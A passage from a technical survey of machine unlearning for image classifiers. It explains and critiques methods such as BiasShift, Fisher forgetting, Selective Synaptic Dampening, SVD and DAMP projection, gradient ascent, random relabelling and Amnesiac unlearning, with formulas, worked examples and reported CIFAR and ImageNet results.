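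Zheng and colleagues consider the bias a more direct way to suppress a class than the weights. The gradient for the absent class's weights is $p_c\,\phi(x)$, which depends on the image and in general has no fixed sign. In ResNet-18, however, the features are averages of non-negative activations, so each gradient step lowers the absent class's weights as well, or leaves them unchanged. A network can therefore suppress a class through its weights while the bias looks normal.

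### What a low bias proves

Zheng and colleagues propose three measures of how far the forgotten classes' biases stand out. The Bias Stability Coefficient (BSC) compares the average bias of the forgotten classes, $\bar b_f$, with that of the retained classes, $\bar b_r$:

$$\text{BSC} = \frac{1}{1 + |\bar b_f - \bar b_r|}$$

The Median Bias Gap (MBG) and Minimal Bias Score (MBS) compare the forgotten biases with the lowest retained one. Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

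$$\text{MBG} = \sigma\big(\operatorname{median}(b_f) - \min(b_r)\big), \qquad \text{MBS} = \sigma\big(\min(b_f) - \min(b_r)\big)$$

MBG or MBS below 50% means that the forgotten bias is lower than every retained bias. MBG and MBS are equal when only one class is forgotten, as in the CIFAR-10 results below. The table shows BSC converted back into a plain difference and includes two standard methods, SSD and SCRUB. SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, and SCRUB trains the network away from its original outputs on that set.

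| Network | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | BSC | Difference in average bias | MBG and MBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.53% | 93.20% | 97.09% | 0.03 | 51.08% |
| Retrained | 95.67% | 0% | 86.29% | 0.16 | 46.51% |
| BiasShift | 96.14% | 0% | 6.26% | 14.97 | almost 0% |
| SCRUB | 95.66% | 0% | 61.08% | 0.64 | 35.03% |
| SSD | 85.24% | 38.76% | 99.50% | 0.01 | 50.46% |

The retrained network falls below the 50% mark even though it never saw the forgotten class, so a low bias does not prove that a network still holds information about that class. A normal bias does not prove that the information is gone, either. The original network scores well because it has forgotten nothing, and SSD has the best score in the table even though it still labels 39% of the forgotten images correctly. Retraining produced nothing close to a difference of 15, so someone probably edited that number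 by hand.

Anyone who can read the final layer can look for an unusually low bias, which can reveal the class the operator removed. On CIFAR-10, this would expose the missing class even after full retraining. The risk depends on the dataset, because the retrained network's MBG was 49.76% on CIFAR-100 and 50.07% on Tiny ImageNet, where the missing class no longer had the lowest bias. It also depends on whether the operator keeps the unused output. Baumhauer and colleagues retrained with one fewer output, which leaves no bias to inspect, though the shorter list of labels may still reveal the removed class.

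An attacker can also identify the forgotten class from the network's weights. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a separate study by an overlapping team, presents an attack that uses only the unlearned network and a small set of images. The attacker copies the network's feature layers, freezes them, and trains new final layers on different subsets of the images. The attacker then measures similarity by taking the dot product of each new layer's weights with those of the unlearned network's final layer. For a simplified model with squared loss, this score is positive for subsets of the retained data and zero for the forgotten class.

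That proof takes the retrained network as its target, so the leak does not depend on poor unlearning. It also assumes that features of forgotten and retained classes are orthogonal, which is doubtful for pairs such as automobiles and trucks.

### Two remedies that leave the features alone

The study that introduced BiasShift proposes two ways of retraining the final layer to hide the outlier. The Two-Stage Bias Gradient Reversal Mechanism (TS-BGRM) starts with a short round of training on the forget set, using the true labels but reversing the gradient of the forgotten class's bias. This training would normally raise that bias and lower the others, but the reversal makes them all fall, so a smaller gap opens between them. A second round, on the retain set, repairs accuracy on the other classes. By then the forgotten class should have a low probability, so its bias receives only small further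 updates.

Lower-Bound Hinge Regularization (LB-HR) instead trains on the retain set with a penalty for biases that fall below a chosen floor $b_{\min}$:

$$L_{\text{LB-HR}} = L + \lambda \sum_{c} \max(0,\, b_{\min} - b_c)^2$$

The sum is over the forgotten classes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when a bias is above the floor and otherwise pushes the bias up in proportion to how far below the floor it is.

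On CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, both remedies gave 0% forget accuracy. TS-BGRM took 11 seconds and kept 96.70% retain accuracy, with a BSC of 97.22% and an MBG of 51.05%. LB-HR took 40 seconds and kept 95.89%, with a BSC of 97.01% and an MBG of 49.68%. When Zheng and colleagues ran TS-BGRM without the gradient reversal, forget accuracy was still 0% but BSC dropped to 86.39%, so the reversal affects the biases as they intended.

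Both remedies freeze the feature layers, so the features are still those of the original network. Since the bias is now ordinary, the final layer's weights must suppress the removed class. This spreads the edit over more parameters and makes the class harder to spot, but it erases nothing from the earlier layers. The remedies also move the bias away from the retrained network's value. That may be worthwhile for an operator who wants to conceal the deletion, but concealment is a different aim from matching a model that never saw the class.

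### Standard methods confined to the final layer

BiasShift is an extreme case, but more elaborate algorithms can also reach the same accuracy without changing the features. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard methods twice, once on the whole network and once on the final layer alone. When the task was to forget one CIFAR-10 class, all seven final-layer versions reduced forget accuracy to 0.01% or less, with retain accuracy between 93.1% and 94.5%. The whole-network versions had retain accuracy between 91.4% and 94.3%, and one of them, fine-tuning on the retain set, still correctly classified 48% of the forgotten images.

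Final-layer results matched whole-network results less closely when there were ten CIFAR-100 classes to forget. SalUn, which retrains selected weights on false labels, left forget accuracy at 4.18% when restricted to the final layer and 0.06% when applied to the whole network. A method that projects out directions associated with the forget set failed in both settings, leaving more than half of the forget-set images correctly labelled.

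Gao and colleagues explain why the final layer can be enough with neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of all images in class $k$ gather around their mean $\mu_k$, the class means spread as far apart as possible, and each weight vector lines up with its own class mean. Gao and colleagues hold these means fixed and apply NegGrad, which raises the loss on the forget set. They prove that the new weights satisfy

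$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\mu_k, \qquad w_i \propto \alpha\mu_i + \beta\mu_k \quad (i \neq k)$$

for some $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's weight vector now points directly away from its images, while the other vectors tilt slightly towards them. If the classifier picks the class whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with the features, the forgotten class always comes last. The result assumes perfect collapse and no biases, and it ranks classes by angle rather than by logit, so real networks follow it only approximately.

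This evidence doesn't prove that the whole-network versions work mainly through the final layer, but *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) suggests that they may. It used existing algorithms to remove 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found networks that scored well on output measures but still had features strongly resembling the original network's. Accuracy cannot settle the question, because it can be the same whether or not the features change.

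## Editing weights directly: noise, dampening and projection

Changing the features requires editing the earlier layers, whose weights affect many classes. Several methods estimate how much each weight or activation pattern matters to the class being forgotten, then edit the network in one step with little or no training.

### Fisher forgetting

Golatkar and colleagues derived Fisher forgetting from their trade-off between retain loss and divergence, which they call the forgetting Lagrangian:

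$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{D_r}(S(w))\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid D)\,\big\|\,P(S_0(w)\mid D_r)\big)$$

Nobody can compute this divergence for a deep network, because it compares all the networks that training might produce. Golatkar and colleagues replace it with an upper bound based on pairs of training runs. Both runs in a pair use the same random seed, but only one includes the forget set. Call the resulting weights $w$ and $w'$. If the operator applies a correction $h(w)$ and then adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, the divergence is at most

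$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h(w)-w')^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(w)-w')\big]$$

where the average is over seeds. The operator can lower this bound by moving the weights towards $w'$, by adding more noise along the gap that remains, or by doing both.

If the loss were quadratic, the correction could close the gap completely. For a network at the end of training, it would be a Newton step,

$$h(w) = w - B^{-1}\nabla L_{D_r}(w)$$

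where $B$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the retain set. Suppose a network has a single weight with the value 3, and its retain loss is $2(w-1)^2$. The gradient is 8 and the second derivative is 4, so the step subtracts 2 and lands on 1, where retraining would have ended. The step doesn't even need the retained images. At the minimum of the full loss, the gradients of the forget set and the retain set cancel, so the forget set and a stored Hessian of the full loss supply everything the formula requires.

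Real losses are not quadratic, so the step misses $w'$ by some error, and the noise has to cover that error. For one weight with curvature $B$, noise of variance $v$ raises the retain loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}Bv$. If the error has variance $\sigma_h^2$, the divergence term is $\lambda\sigma_h^2/2v$. The sum is smallest when

$$v = \sqrt{\lambda\sigma_h^2 / B}$$

The typical size of the noise, $\sqrt{v}$, is therefore proportional to $B^{-1/4}$, so a weight with 16 times the curvature gets half as much noise.

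For ResNet-18, the Hessian would have more than $10^{14}$ entries. Golatkar and colleagues approximate it with the Fisher information, and keep only the diagonal, which has one number per weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_w(y \mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image from the retain set and $y$ is a label drawn from the model's own predictions. A high value means that a small change to the weight would noticeably change predictions on the retained classes. The diagonal ignores interactions between weights, and Golatkar and colleagues found it too crude for the Newton step, though adequate for setting the noise. They therefore dropped the step and kept only the noise:

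$$S(w) = w + (\lambda\sigma_h^2)^{1/4} F^{-1/4} n, \qquad n \sim N(0, I)$$

In their experiments $F^{-1/2}$ worked better than $F^{-1/4}$, which makes the noise fall off more steeply as importance rises.

The heaviest noise falls on the weights that matter least to the retained classes. A weight that helps recognise both cats and dogs has a high $F_i$ and hardly changes, so it keeps whatever information it holds about cats. Without the Newton step, the method also depends on $w$ and $w'$ being close from the start. To keep them close, Golatkar and colleagues pre-trained on CIFAR-100 before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, so that both runs began from the same weights. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover data used in pre-training. Golatkar and colleagues also assume that the forget set is a small part of the data, which is doubtful when it is one class in ten.

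On CIFAR-10, the scrubbed network misclassified every image of the forgotten class. It also misclassified 2.6% of the retained training images, while the retrained network classified all of them correctly. The upper bound on the remaining information was about 458,000 nats (660,000 bits), or about 130 bits for each of the class's 5,000 images. The true amount may be far smaller, but a bound this loose certifies very little. In a simple logistic regression problem, the bound fell below 1 nat.

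The 100% error rate on the forgotten class is weak evidence too. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, note that the original code for Fisher forgetting also removes the forgotten class's output, which would produce that error rate without any noise. The time the network took to relearn the class is stronger evidence. Golatkar and colleagues trained each edited network on the full data again and counted the epochs until its loss fell below a threshold. A network that had only its output weights for the class reset relearned the class quickly. The noisy network took longer, closer to the time the retrained network needed, though some of that delay may reflect general damage from the noise.

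Fisher forgetting is also slow. When Jia and colleagues tested it with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it took 38.9 minutes, while retraining took 43.2. It left 20% forget accuracy, with 99.5% retain accuracy on training images. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, got a much worse result when they removed the "rocket" class from CIFAR-100. Fisher forgetting took eight hours, while retraining took half an hour, and retain accuracy fell to 1.2%, close to chance. Jia and colleagues warn that the method needs careful tuning for each dataset and network, which may explain why the two results differ so much.

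*Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) presents a later version that uses an idea from the theory of neural tangent kernels. It treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights near their pre-trained values. This gives a formula for moving the weights towards those of a retrained network, so less noise is needed. The method assumes that fine-tuning moved the weights only slightly. Foster and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needs even more computation than Fisher forgetting.

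Jia and colleagues also tested influence unlearning, which uses a Newton-like step with a richer approximation of the Hessian. It took 3.25 minutes and left forget accuracy at 12%, so such a step can be practical when the approximation is good enough.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), by Foster and colleagues, compares a weight's importance for the forget set with its importance for the training data as a whole. Let $F_i^f$ be the diagonal Fisher value of weight $i$ on the forget set and $F_i$ its value on all the training data. With a threshold $\alpha$ and a strength $\lambda$, the rule is

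$$w_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \beta_i w_i & \text{if } F_i^f > \alpha F_i \\ w_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \beta_i = \min\left(\frac{\lambda F_i}{F_i^f},\, 1\right)$$

For example, a weight of 0.4 might have an importance of 0.8 for the forget set and 0.05 overall. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Since 0.8 exceeds it, the rule multiplies the weight by 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625, reducing it to 0.025. If the weight's importance for the forget set were 0.49, it would stay at 0.4.

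Foster and colleagues shrank weights rather than deleting them so that the edit would depend on how specialised each weight is. With these settings, though, every selected weight has a ratio above 10 and loses more than 90% of its value, while a weight just below the threshold is unchanged. For face recognition they used $\alpha = 50$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, which effectively deletes the selected weights by leaving each with less than 0.2% of its value.

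The threshold also interacts with the number of classes. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) defines importance as the squared derivative of the loss, averaged over individual images. If the forget set makes up a share $s$ of the data, and $F_i^r$ is the importance on the retain set, then

$$F_i = s F_i^f + (1-s) F_i^r$$

so $F_i^f / F_i$ can never exceed $1/s$. For one of CIFAR-10's ten classes the limit is 10, and a threshold of 10 would select no weights at all. The example above, with a ratio of 16, could only come from a dataset with more classes, such as CIFAR-100. The limit disappears if the code squares the average gradient of a batch instead of averaging the squared gradients of single images, so two implementations with the same threshold can behave very differently.

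Foster and colleagues use the importance on all the data, rather than on the retain set, because the operator can compute it once after training, store one number per weight and discard the training images. Each later request then requires only the forget set. They argue that the two measures are nearly identical when the forget set is small. This is true for most weights, but least true for the specialised ones that SSD is meant to find, because the forget set supplies much of their overall importance.

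When Foster and colleagues removed "rocket" from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, SSD changed 1.7% of the weights and took 120 seconds. Forget accuracy fell to 0%, and retain accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.5%, still above the retrained network's 72.8%. Using a stored importance measure would have saved about 84% of SSD's own computing time. On a vision transformer with 85 million weights, SSD took 656 seconds and retain accuracy stayed at 88.9%.

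Other researchers have found it less dependable. *Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2023) reports that its retain accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 averaged 85.8% over ten choices of forgotten class, with a standard deviation of 25.8 points, so it must have badly damaged the network for some classes. It also needs enough images to estimate importance. On ImageNet, a vision transformer had 79.9% retain accuracy and 0.2% forget accuracy when the method used 9,990 retained images. With 999 images, retain accuracy fell to 55.0% and forget accuracy rose to 20.2%.

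Dampening can also fail when classes are removed one after another. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, tested this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using a slightly different shrinking formula. The first removal worked, with 0% forget accuracy and 86.4% retain accuracy. After the sixth, which targeted dogs, the network still labelled 94.1% of dog images correctly, and retain accuracy had fallen to 77.8%. Foster and colleagues had predicted that retain accuracy would eventually suffer because SSD has no repair step, but they had not predicted that forgetting would fail.

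SSD uses the same threshold and strength at every depth. *FiCABU* (2025), which adapts SSD for small devices, identifies this as a reason for damage to the retained classes, since SSD edits some layers too much and others too little. A loss-free variant of SSD divides each weight's ratio by the largest ratio in its layer. The original rule remains a standard baseline, and *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies it with a threshold of 10 and a strength of 1 to remove single records.

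### Removing directions with singular values

SSD evaluates each weight separately, but a classifier may identify a cat from a combination of many activations, none of them distinctive alone. Kodge and colleagues look for such combinations, which are directions in the space of a layer's inputs. Their method needs no gradients and works on each linear or convolutional layer.

1. Run a small sample of retained images and a small sample of forgotten images through the network, and record the inputs to the layer.
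2. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to each set of inputs. This gives perpendicular directions $u_i$, ordered by the share $s_i$ of the inputs' total squared length that lies along each.
3. Give each direction an importance between 0 and 1, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly importance rises with the share: $$\lambda_i = \frac{\alpha s_i}{(\alpha - 1)s_i + 1}$$
4. Combine the directions, weighted by importance, into a matrix $P_r$ for the retained images and $P_f$ for the forgotten ones.
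5. Remove from $P_f$ what the two have in common, and edit the layer's weights: $$P = P_f(I - P_r), \qquad W' = W(I - P)^\top$$

Editing the weights this way has the same effect on the layer's output as subtracting the unwanted component from its input. Without the weighting in step 3, $P_r$ would be the identity matrix, because a complete set of perpendicular directions spans the whole space. $P$ would then be zero and the network would not change.

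To forget cats in VGG11, an older type of convolutional network, Kodge and colleagues used $\alpha = 3$ for the forgotten images and $\alpha = 100$ for the retained ones. A direction that holds half of the cat images' squared length then has a forget importance of 0.75. If that direction is perpendicular to everything in the retained images, the edit removes 75% of the component along it. If it is one of the retained directions and holds 1% of the retained images' squared length, its retain importance is 0.50 and the edit removes 37%. If it holds half of the retained images' squared length, the edit removes less than 1%. The method therefore removes much less along directions that the retained classes use, even slightly.

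On ImageNet the method needs only about 1,500 images, roughly 0.12% of the training set, including about one for each retained class. With a vision transformer, it reduced forget accuracy from 80.6% to 0.2%, averaged over ten classes removed one at a time, and retain accuracy from 80.0% to 78.5%. Kodge and colleagues estimate that for a transformer with layers 1,280 units wide, the method takes 1.17% of the computation of one epoch of retraining. In their timings, SSD was faster than their method on a GPU but about 60% slower on a CPU.

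The retained sample has to include every class that resembles the forgotten one. When Kodge and colleagues removed the cat class without any dog images in the retained sample, accuracy on dogs fell by 13.7 percentage points. Leaving out any other class lowered that class's accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Without dogs in the sample, features that cats and dogs share look as if they belong to cats alone. The method also assumes that forgotten and retained images differ clearly as groups, so it is not suited to removing scattered images.

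The two values of $\alpha$ need tuning for each class. Kodge and colleagues use a grid search to find the pair that maximises retain accuracy multiplied by the error rate on forgotten images. This score depends only on predicted labels, so blocking the forgotten class's label would be enough to achieve a high score. In their VGG11 experiments, the weights changed most in the later layers, but leaving the early layers unedited raised forget accuracy, so the early edits also contribute to forgetting.

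They also claim that no features specific to the class survive, based on heat maps that show which parts of an image contribute to its "cat" score. These maps depend on the score, so editing the final layer could change them without changing the features. The method's outputs also differ from those of retrained networks. After the method removed automobiles from a CIFAR-10 network, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that 52% of automobile images looked like trucks when judged by their truck logits, compared with 90% in retrained networks.

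A later method, *SEMU* (2025), applies SVD to the gradient of a forgetting loss instead of to the activations and restricts the update to the most important directions it finds.

### DAMP: projecting out what sets the class apart

Hatami and colleagues' DAMP (Depth-Aware Modulation by Projection) finds a direction more simply. It represents each class by the average activation vector of its images and removes one direction per forgotten class from each of five stages of the network.

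At each stage, let $\mu_f$ be the forgotten class's mean and let the columns of $R$ be the means of the retained classes. The first step is to find the part of $\mu_f$ that no combination of retained means can produce:

$$d = \mu_f - R R^{\dagger} \mu_f$$

Here $R^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$, and $RR^\dagger\mu_f$ is the closest point to $\mu_f$ among all combinations of the retained means. Scaling $d$ to length one gives the direction $q$. The edit then weakens the next layer's response to that direction:

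$$W' = W(I - \alpha QQ^\top)$$

For one forgotten class, $Q$ is just $q$. For several, the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions of all the forgotten classes. The biases do not change.

Suppose the retained classes have means (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the forgotten class has mean (1, 2, 2). Combinations of the retained means can match its first two entries but not the third, so the closest point is (1, 2, 0) and $d$ = (0, 0, 2). Dividing by the length gives $q$ = (0, 0, 1), and

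$$I - \alpha qq^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1-\alpha \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit multiplies the third column of $W$ by $1 - \alpha$ and leaves the other columns unchanged. Before the edit, a unit in the next layer with weights (0.5, 1, 3), ignoring its bias, has responses of 0.5 and 1 to the two retained means and 0.5 + 2 + 6 = 8.5 to the forgotten mean. With $\alpha = 1$, the responses to the retained means stay the same and the response to the forgotten mean drops to 2.5. The layer now produces the same output for the forgotten mean as for (1, 2, 0), which is the first retained mean plus twice the second. This resembles what happens when a model retrained without automobiles classifies them as trucks.

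The strength $\alpha$ depends on the stage. Hatami and colleagues train a linear probe to tell forgotten from retained images using the stage's activations, and measure its accuracy $a$ on images held out from its training. At stage $\ell$ of $L$,

$$\alpha_\ell = \min\{1, \max\{0,\, 2a - 1\}\} \cdot \frac{\ell}{L}$$

A probe with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, gives a strength of zero. A probe with 90% accuracy at stage 4 of 5 gives a strength of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In the example, the third weight then falls from 3 to 1.08, and the response to the forgotten mean becomes 4.66. The depth factor protects early layers, which detect edges and textures common to all classes.

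Because of this factor, the edit erases a direction completely only at the last stage, and only if the probe is perfect. Otherwise it weakens the signal but leaves it detectable. Hatami and colleagues describe the rule as free of tunable parameters, but they report in their appendix that they raised $\alpha$ by hand in some experiments, in one case by 3.0 at every stage. With $\alpha = 3.64$, the third weight in the example would change from 3 to −7.92, and the response to the forgotten mean would become −13.34. An edit of this size pushes the network away from the class, but the direction still carries the signal, which is now stronger and has the opposite sign.

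The method needs images of every class to compute the means, but it only has to run them through the network and fit five small probes. It takes all its measurements from the original network. Editing the early stages changes the inputs to later ones, so the directions calculated for the later stages are only approximately right after the edits.

Summarising a class by its mean is a stronger assumption. The edit preserves the response to the average dog, but a dog image with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.5) loses some of its third component. Conversely, if half of the forgotten images lie above the average along a fourth direction and half below, these differences cancel in the mean. The edit then leaves that direction unchanged, although a later layer could use it to recognise both kinds of image. Hatami and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail for classes that have several distinct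 clusters or are not linearly separable, and suggest replacing the mean with a subspace for each class.

It can also fail when there are many classes. The small convolutional network in the experiments passes 128 features to its final layer, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. The means of 190 or more retained classes will normally span all 128 dimensions, so $d$ is zero and nothing can be removed at the last stage, where the edit should be strongest under the rule. This may be one reason forgetting ten Tiny ImageNet classes cut that network's retain accuracy from 54.8% to 34.7%, while ResNet-18, with 512 features, lost about one point.

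### Why sparse networks are easier to edit

All these methods have to deal with information spread across millions of weights. Jia and colleagues reduce that number first by pruning, which sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. They prove a bound on the distance between a retrained network and one that unlearns by raising the loss on the forgotten data:

$$e(m) = O\big(\eta^2 t\,\|m \odot (\theta_t - \theta_0)\|_2\,\sigma(m)\big)$$

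The mask $m$ is 1 for each weight that survives pruning and 0 for the rest. The norm measures how far the surviving weights moved during $t$ training steps with learning rate $\eta$, and $\sigma(m)$ is the largest singular value of the loss's Hessian among those weights. Pruning more weights lowers the bound. The result covers removing a single data point, so it is only suggestive for a class of 5,000 images.

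Their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 support the idea for whole classes. The table gives accuracy on training images, averaged over ten trials, before and after pruning 95% of the weights.

| Method | Forget accuracy, dense | Forget accuracy, 95% sparse | Retain accuracy, dense | Retain accuracy, 95% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 77.5% | 26.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
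| Raising the loss on the forget set | 6.9% | 1.9% | 92.6% | 87.7% |
| Fisher forgetting | 20.1% | 5.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Influence unlearning | 12.2% | 0.5% | 98.0% | 97.2% |

Sparsity helped every method forget, but it worsened the damage from raising the loss. It can also lower accuracy from the start, since retraining at 95% sparsity gave 91.8% test accuracy on the retained classes, compared with 94.8% for a dense network.

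Repeated rounds of pruning and training produce the most accurate sparse networks, but they did not improve unlearning. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the method relies heavily on the training data, including the forget set, to choose which weights to keep. Removing the smallest weights in a single step depends on that data much less.

An operator who doesn't want to prune in advance can fine-tune on the retain set with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values:

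$$\min_\theta\; L_{D_r}(\theta) + \gamma\|\theta\|_1$$

The penalty pushes unimportant weights towards zero during unlearning. When Jia and colleagues tested it on forgetting random images, it worked best if its strength, $\gamma$, started high and fell steadily, so that the network first lost weights and then recovered its accuracy. Unlearning this way took 2.5 minutes, about as long as plain fine-tuning. The penalty also made the network forget whole classes more thoroughly, though they measured forgetting only by accuracy and a membership attack.

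## Fine-tuning with raised loss or false labels

An operator can also make a network forget by training it further. This requires no estimate of which weights matter, because the gradient determines how each weight changes. The methods differ mainly in the labels they give the images to be forgotten and in whether they lower or raise the loss on those images.

### Training on the retained classes alone

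The simplest method leaves out the forget set and continues ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{D_r}(\theta)$$

Fine-tuning on the retain set alone relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning when they train on new data. But the original model has already trained on the retain set and classifies nearly all of its images correctly and with high confidence, so their gradients are close to zero. The weights therefore tend to stay close to their original values, which also let the model recognise cats, the class to be forgotten.

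*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) found that after ten epochs of such training, ResNet-18 still recognised about 40% of the images of a CIFAR-100 class it was meant to forget. On MNIST, the class to forget was the digit 3, and model inversion still produced a somewhat recognisable 3 after ten epochs.

A higher learning rate speeds up forgetting. *Boundary Unlearning* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used a high learning rate on CIFAR-10 and reached 0.2% forget accuracy on training images. Jia and colleagues got 77.5% and Gao and colleagues got 48% with the same basic method on the same dataset, so the training settings probably matter a great deal.

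### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the original training on the forget set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_{D_f}(\theta)$$

The loss on a cat image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to cat. Ordinary training lowers this loss toward its minimum of zero, but the loss has no maximum. It is 4.6 when $p$ is 1%, 13.8 when $p$ is one in a million and 27.6 when $p$ is one in a trillion.

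The steps also grow as forgetting proceeds. The loss gradient for the cat logit is $p - 1$, so ascent lowers that logit in proportion to $1 - p$. For the cat photograph introduced earlier, with $p$ = 84%, this factor is 0.16. By the time $p$ has fallen to 1% and the network no longer recognises the cat, the factor is 0.99. A learning rate high enough to start the process can therefore easily be too high later.

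Because classes share weights, damage to the forget class spreads to the others. If the forget class is cats, weakening a filter that detects fur also lowers the score for dogs. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses, a small ascent step of size $\eta$ on the forget loss changes the retain loss by about $\eta\, g_r \cdot g_f$. At an exact minimum of the full loss, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so a tiny first step would reduce the retain loss. Later steps can raise it, because the update ignores the retain set.

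*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, one gradient ascent step can be enough to unlearn a single image in linear models and two-layer networks. Removing a whole class takes many steps.

### Adding a retain term

NegGrad+, a method from Kurmanji and colleagues, combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In its general form, this kind of training minimises

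$$L_{D_r}(\theta) - c\,L_{D_f}(\theta)$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the ascent. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) keeps $c$ below 1 by taking smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set, to limit instability. The objective still has no lower limit for any positive $c$, because the retain loss stops at zero while the forget loss can keep growing. The operator must decide when to stop. Lowering the cat output in the final layer also satisfies both terms at once, so the objective gives no particular reason to change the features.

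*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) tested ascent with and without training on the retain set, using ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned networks with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either left the network almost unchanged or broke it. Some runs appeared to forget ten random images successfully, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point, which an operator cannot identify without retrained networks for comparison. In one of the more successful cases, removing 0.2% of the data took about 25% as much compute as retraining.

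These experiments removed selected images rather than whole classes, so part of the criticism doesn't apply to class unlearning. A model retrained without randomly chosen images should still recognise most of them, so raising the loss on those images is the wrong objective. When the goal is to remove a whole class, raising the loss at least moves accuracy in the right direction.

Their theory includes a case closer to class removal. A logistic regression model has one weight $w$ and no bias. All retained points lie at $x = 1$ with label $+1$, and all forgotten points lie at $x = -1$ with label $-1$. With the exponential loss they use in place of the logistic one, every point contributes $e^{-w}$. The original and retrained models therefore minimise the same function,

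$$e^{-w} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

which gives $w \approx 1.75$ for both if $\lambda = 0.1$. Descent on one class and ascent on the other minimise

$$e^{-w} - e^{-w} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

which gives $w = 0$. Retraining would have changed nothing, whereas unlearning erases everything the model knew, including how to recognise the retained class. The two classes in this example depend entirely on one weight. Cats and dogs share only some of theirs, so the example explains how the damage arises but says little about its size in a deep network.

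Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also construct a two-parameter network that gradient ascent moves to a worse solution, and fine-tuning cannot recover from it. The example requires the forget and retain sets to contain identical points with the same label, which cannot happen when a whole class is removed.

*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids gradient ascent by training a copy of the model to memorise the forget set, then moving the original weights in the opposite direction. If a weight goes from 0.40 to 0.43 during memorisation, moving it equally far the other way gives 0.37. For one small step, this is the same as gradient ascent. Over many steps, it should be more stable because the gradients shrink as the copy memorises the data. However, a classifier that already fits its training images almost perfectly has little left to memorise, which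 may limit the method's use for class removal.

### Random wrong labels

Random relabelling gives each image to be forgotten a randomly chosen wrong label, then trains with ordinary gradient descent. Graves and colleagues trained on these images together with the retain set. On CIFAR-100, forget accuracy was very low within two epochs and almost zero after five, while accuracy on the other classes stayed high. The loss has a lower bound, so descent cannot decrease it indefinitely, whereas ascent can keep increasing it.

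The original model gives the cat photograph 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 0.6% for each other class. If the random label is "truck", gradient descent raises the truck logit by 0.99 and lowers the cat logit by 0.84 and the dog logit by 0.11, each multiplied by the learning rate. The dog logit falls even though a model retrained without cats would probably classify the photograph as a dog.

Other cat photographs get other wrong labels. Averaged over the nine possible wrong labels, the push on the photograph's cat logit is −0.84, on its dog logit almost zero, and on every other logit about +0.11. Training therefore tends to move the network's predictions for cat photographs towards a uniform distribution over the retained classes, at 11% each, unless it continues long enough for the network to memorise the arbitrary labels. It also trains the network to classify some furry animals as trucks or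 ships, which can shift the boundaries between retained classes.

### Subtracting stored updates

Graves and colleagues' other method, Amnesiac unlearning, requires preparation during the original training. Training proceeds in batches, small groups of images that each produce one update to the weights. The operator records which batches contain each class and saves their updates $\Delta_b$. To forget a class, the operator subtracts the updates from the set $S$ of batches that included it:

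$$\theta' = \theta - \sum_{b \in S} \Delta_b$$

Subtracting the updates from certain batches doesn't recreate a model trained without those batches. If the operator undoes the second of three updates, the third remains, even though it depended on weights that the second had changed. The subtraction also removes what the network learned from retained images in the same batches, so the operator usually has to train the model briefly on the retain set afterward.

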